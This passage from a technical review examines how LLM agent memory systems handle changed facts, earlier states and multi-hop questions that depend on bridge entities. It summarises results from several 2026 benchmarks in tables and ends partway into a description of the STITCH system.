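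Shi and colleagues inserted 400 changes into LoCoMo conversations and asked about both the old and the new value of each fact. With Graphiti as the underlying memory, A-TMA raised accuracy on current values from 48.0% to 72.0%, while accuracy on old values fell slightly, from 56.8% to 55.0%. With A-Mem, which already did well, accuracy on current values rose from 81.2% to 86.0%. mem0 still held both values for only 0.7% of the facts. It answered 11.7% of the questions about old values and only 25.8% of those about current values, so the loss of old values cannot fully explain its poor results.

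In both Murshed's experiment and the Graphiti experiment, the graph already recorded what had changed, and accuracy rose once the search used that information or the reader received it. The evidence for A-TMA itself is weaker. The reader was a model with 3 billion parameters, and results on the ordinary LoCoMo questions were mixed. On questions about time, A-TMA raised Graphiti's F1 from 0.03 to 0.17, but accuracy as judged by a language model fell from 37.1% to 31.8%. The paper's text and table also give different results for removing individual parts of A-TMA, so it is unclear which parts matter.

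On this evidence, marking old records is the safer default for an agent with room to store them, as long as its search takes the marks into account. Deletion makes sense when storage is tight or a user wants a record gone. It is a poor choice where the history matters, as in an audit, and it leaves the agent unable to answer questions about the past.

### Changes that nobody announces

In StaleBench, every new value was stated outright, but real users often leave the listener to infer the change. A user who has said they cycle to work every day might mention months later that they have broken a leg. An assistant planning their travel for the next week should not suggest the bike, even if they never mention the commute. Same-fact detection does not help here, because the leg injury and the commute are different facts.

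Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios around such changes. In half of them, both statements concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one area of life affects another, as with the broken leg. The two statements sit in separate conversations, surrounded by up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated chat. Each scenario comes with three questions:

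- **A direct question:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **A false premise:** what upkeep does the bike need, given that the user rides it daily?
- **A practical request:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives the share of acceptable answers, averaged over both halves of the test. LightMem, mem0 and CUPMem all used GPT-4o-mini as their language model.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
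|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| CUPMem (the researchers' own) | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Nearly every system did poorly when a question assumed something that was no longer true. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized the change when asked about it directly, but in most cases it went along with the outdated assumption when the question took it for granted. Nearly all systems also did worse when a change in one area of life affected another. On direct questions, for example, Gemini scored 92% when both statements concerned the same area and 69% when they did not. An agent can also have the right fact and still behave as it did before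 the change.

Chao and colleagues examined where LightMem loses new information. For direct and false-premise questions, its search returned the new statement among the top 20 results in 77.5% of cases. But the old statement ranked first in more than 84% of cases, and LightMem failed 99% of the false-premise questions even when the new statement was present. When storing a new statement, LightMem found the old one among the three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update.

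CUPMem, a prototype, checks old memories as soon as a new conversation arrives. It sorts memories into a fixed set of life areas, such as health or routine. When something changes, it also examines other areas that the change might affect, and a language model decides whether each old memory still holds, has been replaced, is out of date or has become uncertain. Only memories that pass this check count as current when the user asks a question. With the same small language model, this method raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

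The improvement is too large to dismiss, but CUPMem was designed for this kind of problem and depends on a fixed list of life areas. It scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on practical requests, and it cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on a long desert holiday. Although human experts reviewed all the scenarios, a perfect score would probably require a model to draw a few conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came out within weeks of each other but scored very differently, so it is also risky to guess how the models of late 2026 would do.

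### Keeping track when nothing is missing

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish finding a fact from knowing what is currently true once all the facts are available, two abilities that most tests mix together. They call a failure of the second ability "state drift".

The first test for drift used a version of LongMemEval where the prompt contains all the relevant conversations, which rules out search errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judge models from two families both classified 16 of those errors as drift, more than any other type. Drift therefore made up 44% of the errors and affected about 5% of the questions. The 44% may be too high, because human annotators attributed errors to drift less often than the judge models did.

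Their own test, StateMemBench, makes drift easier to identify. A program generates each scenario as a series of changes and replays them to compute the correct answer. It also computes what a careless reader would say, for instance one that always trusts the most frequently mentioned value. The grader can then tell a predicted mistake from an unrelated one. The scenarios state every dependency openly, so the models do not have to infer that one fact affects another, as they do in STALE. There are five types, shown here with hotel examples:

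| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | The price rises to $180, but the agent still quotes $165 |
| Salience | The user sets a $200 limit once, while a friend's $250 limit keeps coming up, and the agent uses $250 |
| Sequence | The agent noted that the hotel and $100 of meals come to $265, and does not recalculate after the price rise |
| Compound | Several of these problems occur together |
| Anti-trap | The hotel raises a price that does not apply to Day 2, and the agent wrongly discards the $180 |

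The 234 scenarios contain 322 questions. Most conversations are only about 3,000 tokens long, and even the longest have about 15,000, so everything fits easily into a context window. The scores were low all the same:

| Memory | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Embedding retrieval | 20.5% | 13.0% |
| GraphRAG | 17.4% | 22.4% |
| mem0 | 17.7% | 14.9% |
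| A-Mem | 19.9% | 12.7% |
| StateMem (the researchers' own) | 36.3% | 23.3% |

When DeepSeek had the whole conversation in its prompt, 64% of its answers made the mistake the program had predicted. With StateMem, the share fell to 49%.

StateMem extracts facts from every turn and records which ones depend on which. When a fact changes, it marks the old version as replaced and flags everything that depended on it, so that the model recalculates those values before answering. With DeepSeek, extraction alone scored 17.4%, and marking replaced facts raised this to 29.8%. Tracking dependencies did not improve the overall score, which was slightly higher without it, at 37.3%. With Qwen, StateMem's lead over GraphRAG was too small to be meaningful.

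These scores probably understate the models' ability, because Fan and colleagues designed the questions to catch careless reading and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. They also tested a simpler method on 60 of the scenarios. Before answering, the model rereads the conversation, writes out the history of each relevant value, and applies a few rules, such as that later values replace earlier ones. With DeepSeek and mem0's search results, this raised accuracy from 28.3% to 71.7%. A control in which the model reread the same text and took ordinary notes reached 56.7%, so most of the gain came from rereading and note-taking, and the rest from tracing the changes.

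With Qwen, this method scored at least 56.7% on the same scenarios, whichever memory system supplied the search results, while StateMem scored 28.3%. When the whole conversation fits in the prompt, an agent may therefore do better by working out the current state when a question is asked than by updating it after every turn. Fan and colleagues also tried 60 LongMemEval questions, on which DeepSeek scored between 5 points lower and 5 points higher when tracing the changes than when using ordinary notes, so the benefit seems to depend on how much the facts change.

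## Can agents recall an earlier state after many revisions?

A user may want to know what the Harbour Hotel first quoted for Day 2, or how much the price has gone up since. The answers are $165 and $15, but an agent that has overwritten $165 with $180 can give neither. Keeping both prices lets the agent answer these questions, but it may again give the old price when asked for the current one.

### Keeping old values without confusing the reader

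Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026), in *TEM*, tested recall of both present and past facts. In their example, a user moves from Shanghai to Chengdu and then to Suzhou. The correct answer is Suzhou if the question is where the user lives now, but Shanghai if it is where the user lived before Chengdu. Their test has 420 questions about 60 invented people, with 180 about the present and 240 about the past.

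The experiment compared a memory that keeps only the latest value, one that keeps every value in order, and one that keeps the same ordered list but marks each replaced value as "historical". The table shows how often the answer contained the right name, both for 60 questions about where someone lived before their latest move and for all 420 questions.

| Model | Earlier home: latest only | Earlier home: all values | Earlier home: all, marked | All questions: latest only | All questions: all values | All questions: all, marked |
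|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 41.7% | 98.3% | 43.3% | 19.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.3% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 29.8% | 48.1% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% | 41.4% | 74.5% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 76.7% | 96.7% | 34.8% | 55.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping every value without marking the outdated ones hurt Llama's performance overall but helped the other three models. All four did much better when the outdated values were marked.

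This test was easy because each person's whole history came to only about 200 tokens, and an answer counted as correct even if it named a wrong city as well as the right one. The marks made almost no difference when Song and colleagues tried them on LoCoMo conversations, perhaps because few LoCoMo questions depend on a replaced value.

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) stores when each value started and stopped applying, which a "historical" mark alone does not show. In the paper's example, a service runs PostgreSQL 14 from day 1, and a log shows a move to PostgreSQL 16 on day 9. A query on day 10 about what the service ran on day 6 returns PostgreSQL 14, because that value's period includes day 6.

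One test used simulated histories of a coding agent. A release of mem0 that overwrites old values correctly answered 27 of 93 questions about the past, and another 27 of its answers gave a later value for an earlier date. LEDGER answered 69 correctly, and a model with the whole history in its prompt answered 74. But these histories were only about 2,000 tokens long, and LEDGER scored higher than the full-history model on all question types combined (90.9% against 82.1%).

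Islam and colleagues built both the system and the test. They caution that overwriting may not explain the whole gap, because mem0 also extracts and searches for facts differently. LEDGER can also get dates wrong because it starts each period when someone mentions the change, so "we migrated last Tuesday" gets today's date.

In *CALM* (2026), the memory keeps old and new states and uses the question to select which ones the model receives. This beat the strongest alternative by 3.7 percentage points on current states and 9.3 points on earlier ones. An agent can therefore get better at recalling both without deleting old states.

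### Fifteen thousand questions about changing records

The tests above involve few changes per fact. *MINTEval* has 15,631 questions about 595 much busier histories, which come from four sources:

| Source | What changes | Histories | Average updates | Average tokens | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, a set of very simple stories | Where people and objects are | 99 | 42 | 300 | 5,656 |
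| HorizonBench, a set of simulated chats | A user's preferences | 100 | 142 | 274,000 | 6,905 |
| Wikipedia | The text of an article | 196 | 99 | 195,000 | 1,492 |
| GitHub | The code of a project | 200 | 61 | 86,000 | 1,578 |

Histories from the four sources average 86 updates and 138,800 tokens. The researchers used templates to write the questions about stories and chats. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the others after reading the full histories, and human annotators judged 95.6% of a sample of 405 questions to be valid.

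There are five types of question:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Latest value | Who last dropped the football? |
| Earlier state | Two edits ago, which team did the article list as the 1919 county champion? |
| Ordering | Who has dropped the milk, from earliest to latest? |
| Counting | How many different version numbers has the project ever had? |
| Multi-hop | What was episode 5 called just before the third change to episode 4's title? |

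Ordering, counting and multi-hop questions all require combining several facts, which the researchers call aggregation.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writing the answers, MemAgent had the best overall score of the six systems tested, at 33.4%, followed by HippoRAG (32.3%), standard retrieval (29.5%), Mem-α (28.0%) and AtomMem (22.1%). Putting as much of the history as possible into the prompt scored 21.0%. MemAgent is given the question while it reads the history, so it can take notes accordingly, which an ordinary agent can't do.

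The next table averages the six systems:

| Source | Latest value | Earlier state | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 71.3% | 30.6% | 49.2% |
| HorizonBench | 9.1% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Wikipedia | 36.5% | 23.5% | 18.4% |
| GitHub | 73.4% | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| All four | 47.5% | 21.0% | 26.5% |

Agents recalled earlier states less than half as often as latest values, but the "latest value" label is misleading for some sources. One GitHub question with that label asks who first added a file. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) sorted Wikipedia questions from *MINTEval* by the time they ask about and found 419 about earlier states, 745 about changes or totals, and only four about the current state.

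The bAbI stories give a cleaner comparison. Even the longest has about 900 tokens, so each story fits easily in the prompt, yet the average fell from 71.3% to 30.6%. Some of that drop probably comes from counting. One question is about where Daniel was "for the sixteenth most recent time", and a model can remember every move and still miscount.

The need to count may also explain an apparent conflict with the test of 39 models, which recalled first values better than last ones. A model can find a first value without counting because it is at the start of the list, while an earlier state in *MINTEval* can be anywhere in the middle.

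### Distance, dates and distractors

On Wikipedia questions, accuracy fell as the answer lay further back in the revision history. It fell most for retrieval and the full-history prompt, and less for systems that build a memory as they read. A phrase such as "42 edits before the latest version" is almost useless in a similarity search, because many revisions of an article are nearly identical and comparing embeddings does not count them. Retrieval still answered about 30% of the questions about earlier states correctly, perhaps because a neighbouring revision often contains the same value.

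The researchers also questioned the systems after every five facts of a bAbI story. Here is how accuracy changed as the stories grew:

| System | Up to 10 facts | 31–50 facts | 81 facts or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 98% | 79% | 44% |
| Mem-α | 95% | 64% | 41% |
| MemAgent | 84% | 65% | 51% |
| Standard retrieval | 70% | 43% | 26% |
| HippoRAG | 78% | 16% | 6% |

On earlier-state questions alone, accuracy with the full history fell from 94% in stories of up to 15 facts to 9% in stories of 81 or more. But the questions also became harder, because only longer stories contain enough moves to ask about, for example, Daniel's sixteenth most recent location. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the main results, where accuracy with the full history was only about 30% on complete bAbI stories, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

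When the researchers added a date and time to every fact and question, accuracy fell much less with distance. They take this as a sign that dates reduce interference between similar facts. Dates also remove the need to count, so the experiment cannot show how much each effect contributes.

However, a wrong date in memory can lead to a wrong answer. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes two GitHub questions, one where stored dates were useful and one where a stored date was wrong. The first asks which version of the package spotipy a project used just after it added another package, tabulate. The memory system MemOS had turned both changes into short dated sentences and answered correctly, while plain retrieval missed the relevant change. The second asks when a project first added a certain file. The correct answer is 2016, but MemOS had stored a summary with a placeholder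 date and answered 2024.

In another bAbI experiment, *MINTEval* inserted one, three or five irrelevant sentences between facts. Accuracy generally fell as the number of sentences increased. Surprisingly, sentences from novels hurt retrieval more than sentences in the style of the stories. But *MINTEval* had removed any inserted sentence with the same subject and object as a real fact, so the similar sentences did not directly conflict with the facts, as two prices for one hotel would.

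Repeated rewriting can also damage a memory. MemAgent reads a history in chunks and rewrites its notes after each one. Larger chunks meant fewer rewrites and generally better answers, especially to questions about counting and earlier states. For example, if each rewrite had a 98% chance of preserving an old fact, the fact would have an 82% chance of surviving 10 rewrites and a 13% chance of surviving 100.

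### Adding records instead of editing them

AtomMem and Mem-α can each insert, edit or delete records. Insertions made up 87.6% of AtomMem's operations and 65.9% of Mem-α's, while edits made up 3.7% and 34.1%. Mem-α hardly ever deleted anything.

The researchers suggest two reasons: a revision rarely specifies which earlier fact it changes, and both systems process text in large chunks, so they can easily overlook a small difference. The systems then store the new text as a separate record, and contradictory versions accumulate.

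They regard this bias as a fault, but inserting a record at least preserves the old value. Mem-α recalled the latest values better than AtomMem in all four sources. It also recalled earlier states better in three, but on GitHub it scored 4.8% to AtomMem's 19.0%. Mem-α's edits may have overwritten the code's history, but the two systems also use different models and store information differently, so the comparison can't show whether editing caused the gap.

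Heavy compression caused a clearer loss. SimpleMem averaged 30.3% overall and only 12.7% on Wikipedia, even when the stronger Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the answers. In LoCoMo, it compresses about 4,400 characters of dialogue into 5–10 records. For the long revisions in *MINTEval*, it fits about 184,000 characters into the same number. It is also designed to avoid repetition, which suits casual conversation but not an article whose successive versions differ by a few words. Small edits tend to disappear, along with the revision numbers needed to find them.

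### Missing evidence and misread evidence

To find where answers went wrong, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite check what four of the systems had retrieved or stored for Wikipedia questions. They left out ordering and counting questions because the text often does not state those answers directly. The reader model received the evidence it needed in only 58.3% of cases. In 25.2% of all cases, it had the evidence but still answered incorrectly, so it answered about 33% correctly.

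The researchers conclude that retrieval and memory construction are the main bottleneck, since they account for a loss of 41.7 points. This partly reflects the order of the calculation, because a reader can only lose points on questions for which the evidence arrived. Among those questions, it answered about 57% correctly:

$$\frac{58.3 - 25.2}{58.3} \approx 0.57$$

If the reader always received the evidence and stayed equally reliable, the score would be about 57%. With a perfect reader and unchanged evidence, it would be 58.3%. Perfecting either stage alone would therefore help about equally, assuming the questions with missing evidence are no harder to answer than the rest.

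### Larger windows and newer models

Qwen scored low with the full history partly because most of the text did not fit in its context window of 65,000 tokens. The average history had 195,000 tokens on Wikipedia and 274,000 in the chats. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which has a window of a million tokens, scored over 80% on latest-value and earlier-state questions combined when given the full histories, far better than any retrieval or memory system tested.

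Switching to Gemini raised scores by 55.7% when the model could see the full history, but by only 1.7% on average when a retrieval or memory system chose what it saw.

Strict scoring also lowered the results. An answer had to match the reference exactly after minor clean-up, except in the chats, where the model chose from a list of options. A judge that gave partial credit raised the average from 21.0% to 28.9% for earlier states and from 47.5% to 49.5% for latest values, so earlier states remained much harder to recall.

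For a newer model, He and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna at a low reasoning setting on a tenth of the benchmark, with a language model judging the answers:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full history | 39.7% |
| Mem-T | 38.4% |
| PlugMem | 37.8% |
| Retrieval with a follow-up search | 34.5% |
| MemoryOS | 33.2% |
| Retrieval with one search | 29.9% |
| A-Mem | 27.1% |

Only two of the 11 memory systems, Mem-T and PlugMem, beat retrieval with a follow-up search. The 39.7% for the full history is consistent with Gemini's 80%, because the 39.7% figure also covers the three types of aggregation question, and 44% of the sampled questions concern the difficult chats. He et al. do not report separate results for earlier states, so we cannot tell whether Luna has narrowed that gap.

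Many models struggle with the chats even without *MINTEval*'s questions. On one version of the original test, *HorizonBench* (2026), 25 models averaged 26.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.7% and GPT-5 scored 13.5%.

A strong model can also fail when it has to work out a state from a long series of changes. *When Context Changes* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the complete history and the rules for 40 such scenarios, then asked about the current state. The model answered 18 correctly, gave an outdated value for 13, and reached its limit of 128,000 output tokens before answering the other nine. When the prompt instead contained a summary of the current state, the model answered all 40 correctly. The experiment did not ask about earlier states, but an agent might recall them better if it saved a dated copy of the state after each important change and looked it up instead of replaying the whole history.

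## Why do agents miss links in a chain of facts?

Some questions need several records, but name only the subject of the first. Suppose a user asks the travel agent how late Priya's manager can cancel his hotel room. Its external memory holds these records among many others:

| Record | Words in common with the question |
|---|---|
| Priya reports to Tom | Priya |
| Tom is staying at the Harbour Hotel | hotel |
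| The Harbour Hotel lets guests cancel until noon | hotel, cancel |
| Priya can cancel her hotel room until 6 pm | Priya, hotel, room, cancel |

The answer is noon, and the agent needs the first three records to reach it. Tom and the Harbour Hotel are bridge entities, because each links two facts in the chain and the question names neither. A single search will probably rank the fourth record first and may also return the first. It is unlikely to return the third record, because every hotel in memory has a similar cancellation record. If the agent then answers "6 pm", its answer is true of a different booking.

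*E-mem* (2026) describes a case from *LoCoMo* in which the question is where Caroline moved from four years ago. A similarity search found her remark that she had known her friends for four years, since leaving her home country. It missed a message in the next session that names the country as Sweden, because that message is about a necklace from her grandmother and does not look relevant to a question about moving.

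Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MemMachine*, call this the late binding problem. They work at MemVerge, which develops the MemMachine memory system. Their example is the question of who employs the spouse of Acme's CEO. An agent can't write a useful search for the employer until it has found out who the CEO is, and then who the spouse is. They argue that no single search can solve this, however good the embedding model. That is a fair description of a memory with thousands of records, but it is too strong for a small memory, where a search set to return enough records will retrieve almost everything.

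### How losses compound

If an agent finds each needed record with probability $p$, independently of the others, it finds all $n$ of them with probability $p^n$. With a 90% chance per link, the chance of finding all four links in a chain is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

To find all four links 90% of the time, the agent would have to find each one 97.4% of the time. Misses probably cluster in difficult questions, so the formula should somewhat underestimate how often chains are complete. In the extreme case, where the agent misses every link in the same 10% of questions, it still completes the chains in the other 90%.

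An agent that takes notes as it reads can lose a link even when it knows the question in advance. For example, it may read the Harbour Hotel's cancellation rule before it learns that Tom is staying there, and leave the rule out of its notes because it looks irrelevant. In *Look Back to Reason Forward*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this problem and let the agent search its earlier notes. With 6,400 documents to read, their 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80.8% of questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. MemAgent, which cannot search its earlier notes, scored 75.8%. The two were also trained differently, so the search may not account for the whole gap. Searching also cannot recover a rule that the agent never wrote down.

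### Searching one link at a time

Qiu tests this failure in *Bridge Starvation* with chains of two to five links, or "hops", in contexts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. The proposed repair repeats the search several times. Between searches, a language model reads the results and writes one short bridge entity, such as "Tom", to search for next. Each accuracy figure below comes from 30 questions at 128,000 tokens, and the last column gives the 95% margin of error for a sample that small.

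| Links | Accuracy with the repair | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.89–1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.74–0.97 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.83–0.99 |

The scores for three and four links differ by only two questions, so they do not show that longer chains are easier. Both are within three percentage points of the score for a model given exactly the right records. The repair also beat several established methods that alternate between reasoning and searching. Perhaps a bare name works well because it leaves out the original question's words, which would pull the search back towards Priya.

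At five links, evidence coverage fell to 0.75. This is probably the average share of needed facts that the search found, since 0.75 of 30 questions is not a whole number. If so, the search missed more than one of the five facts on average. The model also began to make mistakes when combining the facts it received.

Wang and colleagues built a similar repair into MemMachine. A language model first decides whether a question involves a chain. If it does, the system searches up to three times. After each search, the model judges whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, writes a new query using only names that appear in the evidence. Three searches would usually be too few for a five-link chain.

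On HotpotQA, the option to search this way raised accuracy from 91.2% to 93.2%, a gain of ten questions out of 500. Each chained question used about 5,700 extra tokens. On WikiMultiHop, a similar dataset, with the passages for all questions mixed together, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 92.6%. But the reported share of supporting facts found fell from 91.7% to 83.3%, so finding more links cannot explain that gain unless the reported figure is a mistake.

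More searches do not help if the agent only rewords the question. In an example from *MemMA* (2026), an agent trying to find out when Melanie went to the museum rewrote its query five times, with versions such as "Melanie museum trip date", and the results drifted towards memories of parks, beaches and camping. A second search can even make results worse. In *Anchored Confabulation* (2026), a method that searched twice scored 0.260 on HotpotQA, while a single search of the same index scored 0.392. Earlier work had found the two-search method helpful, so the result depends on the setup.

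### Accuracy by number of links

*Profile-Graph Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhu, 2026) measures accuracy at each chain length with MemHop, a set of 1,000 questions about ten invented social networks. One question is what instrument Alice's roommate plays. Her roommate is Bob, who plays the piano, but mem0 answered "guitar" because its search found that Alice plays the guitar.

Zhu's own system, ProGraph, writes a short profile of each person. Alice's profile mentions that she lives with Bob, so after retrieving it, ProGraph checks whether Bob's profile is similar enough to the question. If it is, ProGraph adds it, then repeats the process up to five times. This follows links without a knowledge graph, where one missing link would break every chain that passes through it. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers.

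| System | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed evidence in the prompt | 97.6% | 78.8% | 84.0% | 87.2% | 88.3% |
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 91.6% | 76.0% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 72.5% |
| ProGraph | 91.6% | 74.8% | 81.0% | 76.1% | 71.7% |
| HippoRAG | 84.4% | 47.2% | 45.5% | 50.6% | 50.8% |
| Standard retrieval | 83.6% | 47.2% | 42.0% | 47.2% | 52.5% |
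| A-Mem | 68.8% | 34.0% | 33.5% | 28.9% | 36.7% |
| mem0 | 54.0% | 28.4% | 35.5% | 32.2% | 32.5% |

Turning off the step that follows names lowered ProGraph's average from 80.1% to 57.5%, about the same as HippoRAG and standard retrieval. This is good evidence that the other systems fail on these questions largely because they do not follow links.

But the losses do not simply compound. If standard retrieval had kept its 83.6% success rate at every link, accuracy would have fallen to 70% at two links and 41% at five. Instead, it fell to 47.2% at two links and then stayed roughly level. It may have leveled off because each network has only four or five people. A long chain therefore involves nearly everyone, and a search that returns records about most of them has a fair chance of including the right one.

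Zhu sorted ProGraph's 199 wrong answers into 163 failures to follow the chain, 25 refusals to answer and 11 cases where a profile had lost a detail. The 163 probably include many errors unrelated to missing links, because they cover every wrong answer to a question with two or more links except refusals. ProGraph failed 178 of these questions, and the model failed 122 even when it received only the needed evidence. Its instructions in that test made it cautious, and looser ones raised its overall accuracy from 87.2% to 95.5%.

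Following more links also brings in more irrelevant profiles. For five-link questions, raising the limit from one round to five increased the number of profiles from about 8 to 20. Zhu estimates that if this lowered the chance of choosing the right person at each step from 92% to 85%, the chance of completing the chain would fall from 66% to 44%. The measured drop was much smaller, from 74.2% to 71.7%, or three questions out of 120.

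### When the bridge entity recurs

A bridge entity can also lead the agent into the wrong episode. Suppose Tom has stayed at a different hotel on each of 20 trips. The agent correctly finds that Priya's manager is Tom and searches for Tom's hotel, but the result comes from an earlier trip. The third search then returns the correct cancellation rule for the wrong hotel. Each record fits the one before it, so the mistake is hard to notice.

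One ambiguous link can cause more failures than the other links combined. In the raffle model of similarity search, a correct record with a lead of 0.06 over 19 rivals came first 51% of the time. If the record of Tom's current trip has that lead and the other two links each succeed 90% of the time, an agent that follows the first result completes the whole chain only 41% of the time. The second query should therefore keep details such as the date or purpose of the trip, as well as the name "Tom".

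No study seems to isolate cases where a link is missing and the bridge entity also recurs under different goals. CAME-Bench has multi-hop questions over recurring entities, but its scores do not separate the two causes. *BridgeRAG* (2026) finds that a wrong first passage can harm the ranking in the second search. Such bridge errors accounted for 38% of the gap between its results and those of a perfect search.

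The closest evidence comes from FactConsolidation, a test in which later facts replace earlier ones. Entities therefore recur with different versions of a fact, but not under different goals. According to *MoM* (2026), 55–63% of the facts in its histories change at least once. If the links in a three-link chain were a random sample of those facts, more than 90% of chains would include at least one fact that also has an outdated version.

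Removing the outdated versions is not enough. In *Contract Memory Compiler* (2026), a model that saw only current facts answered 97.25% of single-link questions but 21.50% of questions about chains. A system that selected current facts and then followed the links scored 97.25% and 78.25%. Its accuracy on chains depended on how many links it could follow:

| Maximum links followed | Accuracy on chains |
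|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50% |
| 2 | 54.00% |
| 3 | 71.75% |
| 5 | 78.25% |

A fix for stale answers can delete a fact that the agent needs to complete a chain. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a system that groups facts and keeps only the newest in each group. If it groups Tom's hotel with Tom's employer by mistake, it deletes the older fact. When GPT-4o-mini did the grouping in one step, only 34 of 100 multi-hop questions had both of the groups they needed.

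### Facts that the request does not bring to mind

The records contain every link in the chains above, but sometimes a link is general knowledge that nobody has stored. A user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, weeks later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy matters, but the request mentions neither nuts nor allergies.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, built 125 such tasks, called InMind. They placed each personal fact in a long conversation history and let 38 more sessions pass. They then asked about the fact directly and made a request that depended on it. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers. The memory systems in this table used the larger of two embedding models:

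| Setup | Direct question correct | Fact reached the model for the request | Request handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in the prompt | not tested | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| Plain embedding search | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| A-Mem | 100.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| A-RAG | 93.6% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| mem0 | 76.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| xMemory | 91.2% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
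| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% |

A-Mem recalled every fact when asked directly, but handled fewer than one request in ten correctly. Testing an agent by asking "What am I allergic to?" would therefore give a user false reassurance. Plain search handled 16.0% of requests correctly, although the fact reached the model in only 6.4%, so some of the correct answers probably came from general caution.

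A-RAG could search up to 15 times per request, but this hardly helped. Li and colleagues explain that more searches are no use if the agent does not think of the right possibility. In their example, a user who owns a cat asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, but searching for "lilies" or "What about this user could make lilies dangerous?" does not find the cat, because the stored fact resembles neither query. The agent has to think of cats first and then search for "Does the user have a cat?" It may also need to check for birds, toddlers and housemates with allergies.

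Always showing the model important facts works better. When a model maintained a profile of up to 200 lines and saw all of it with every request, it handled 68.8% of requests correctly. But a profile helps only if it includes the right facts, and it runs out of space as facts accumulate. MemoryOS also keeps a profile, but the needed fact seldom reached the model. Even when a model sees the right fact, it may not use it. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) found that a model could retrieve the right rule and fail to apply it, although presenting the rule differently fixed most of these failures.

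The InMind scores don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their first 1,000 candidate tasks because a standard keyword or embedding search could have connected the fact to the request. The test also doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings, so an agent that warned every user about nuts, pets and medicines might score well.

### How often does a question need a bridge?

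Multi-hop questions in LoCoMo, the most common test of conversational memory, rarely depend on a bridge entity, meaning one that links the facts but isn't named in the question. In *PRISM*, Peng, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 50 of the 282 multi-hop questions and found only three that did. For 36 of the 50, all the evidence shared a name or topic with the question, so a single search could plausibly find it. The remaining 11 fit neither description.

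Three out of 50 is 6%, with a 95% interval of 2.1% to 16.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the 282 questions need a bridge, with a range of 6 to 47. Even 47 would be only 3% of the 1,540 LoCoMo questions that researchers usually score. Nearly three-quarters of those 1,540 cite a single piece of evidence, so they have no chain to follow.

A system can do well on LoCoMo's multi-hop questions without being able to follow links between facts. Switching off PRISM's component for following links between records made 43 answers worse and 43 better. Turning off the same kind of step in ProGraph lowered its score by 22.6 points on MemHop but only 0.7 on LoCoMo. MemMachine's chained search did not help on LoCoMo either, where accuracy went from 90.5% to 90.2%.

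Bridges may be more common in an agent's work than in LoCoMo's casual conversations. A programming agent might have to trace an error to a function, the function to a library, and the library to the person who maintains it. Nobody seems to have published a count of such questions in real agent logs. Applying Peng and colleagues' annotation method to the logs in AMA-Bench would be a useful start.

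## Does labelling memories by goal and episode help?

An agent that looks up the Harbour Hotel for Day 1 and again for Day 2 stores two records that a similarity search can barely distinguish, even though the agent had a different goal each time. STITCH, a memory system from Yang, Jiang and colleagues, stores a goal label with every record and ranks records by their labels before using similarity. RaMem, from Yang, Kan and colleagues, does something comparable with dates and conversation sessions. Both systems outperformed the systems they were compared with in their developers' tests, but each can separate only certain kinds of records, and no independent group seems to have repeated either result.

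### How STITCH works

STITCH has a language model process each step of the trajectory as it arrives:

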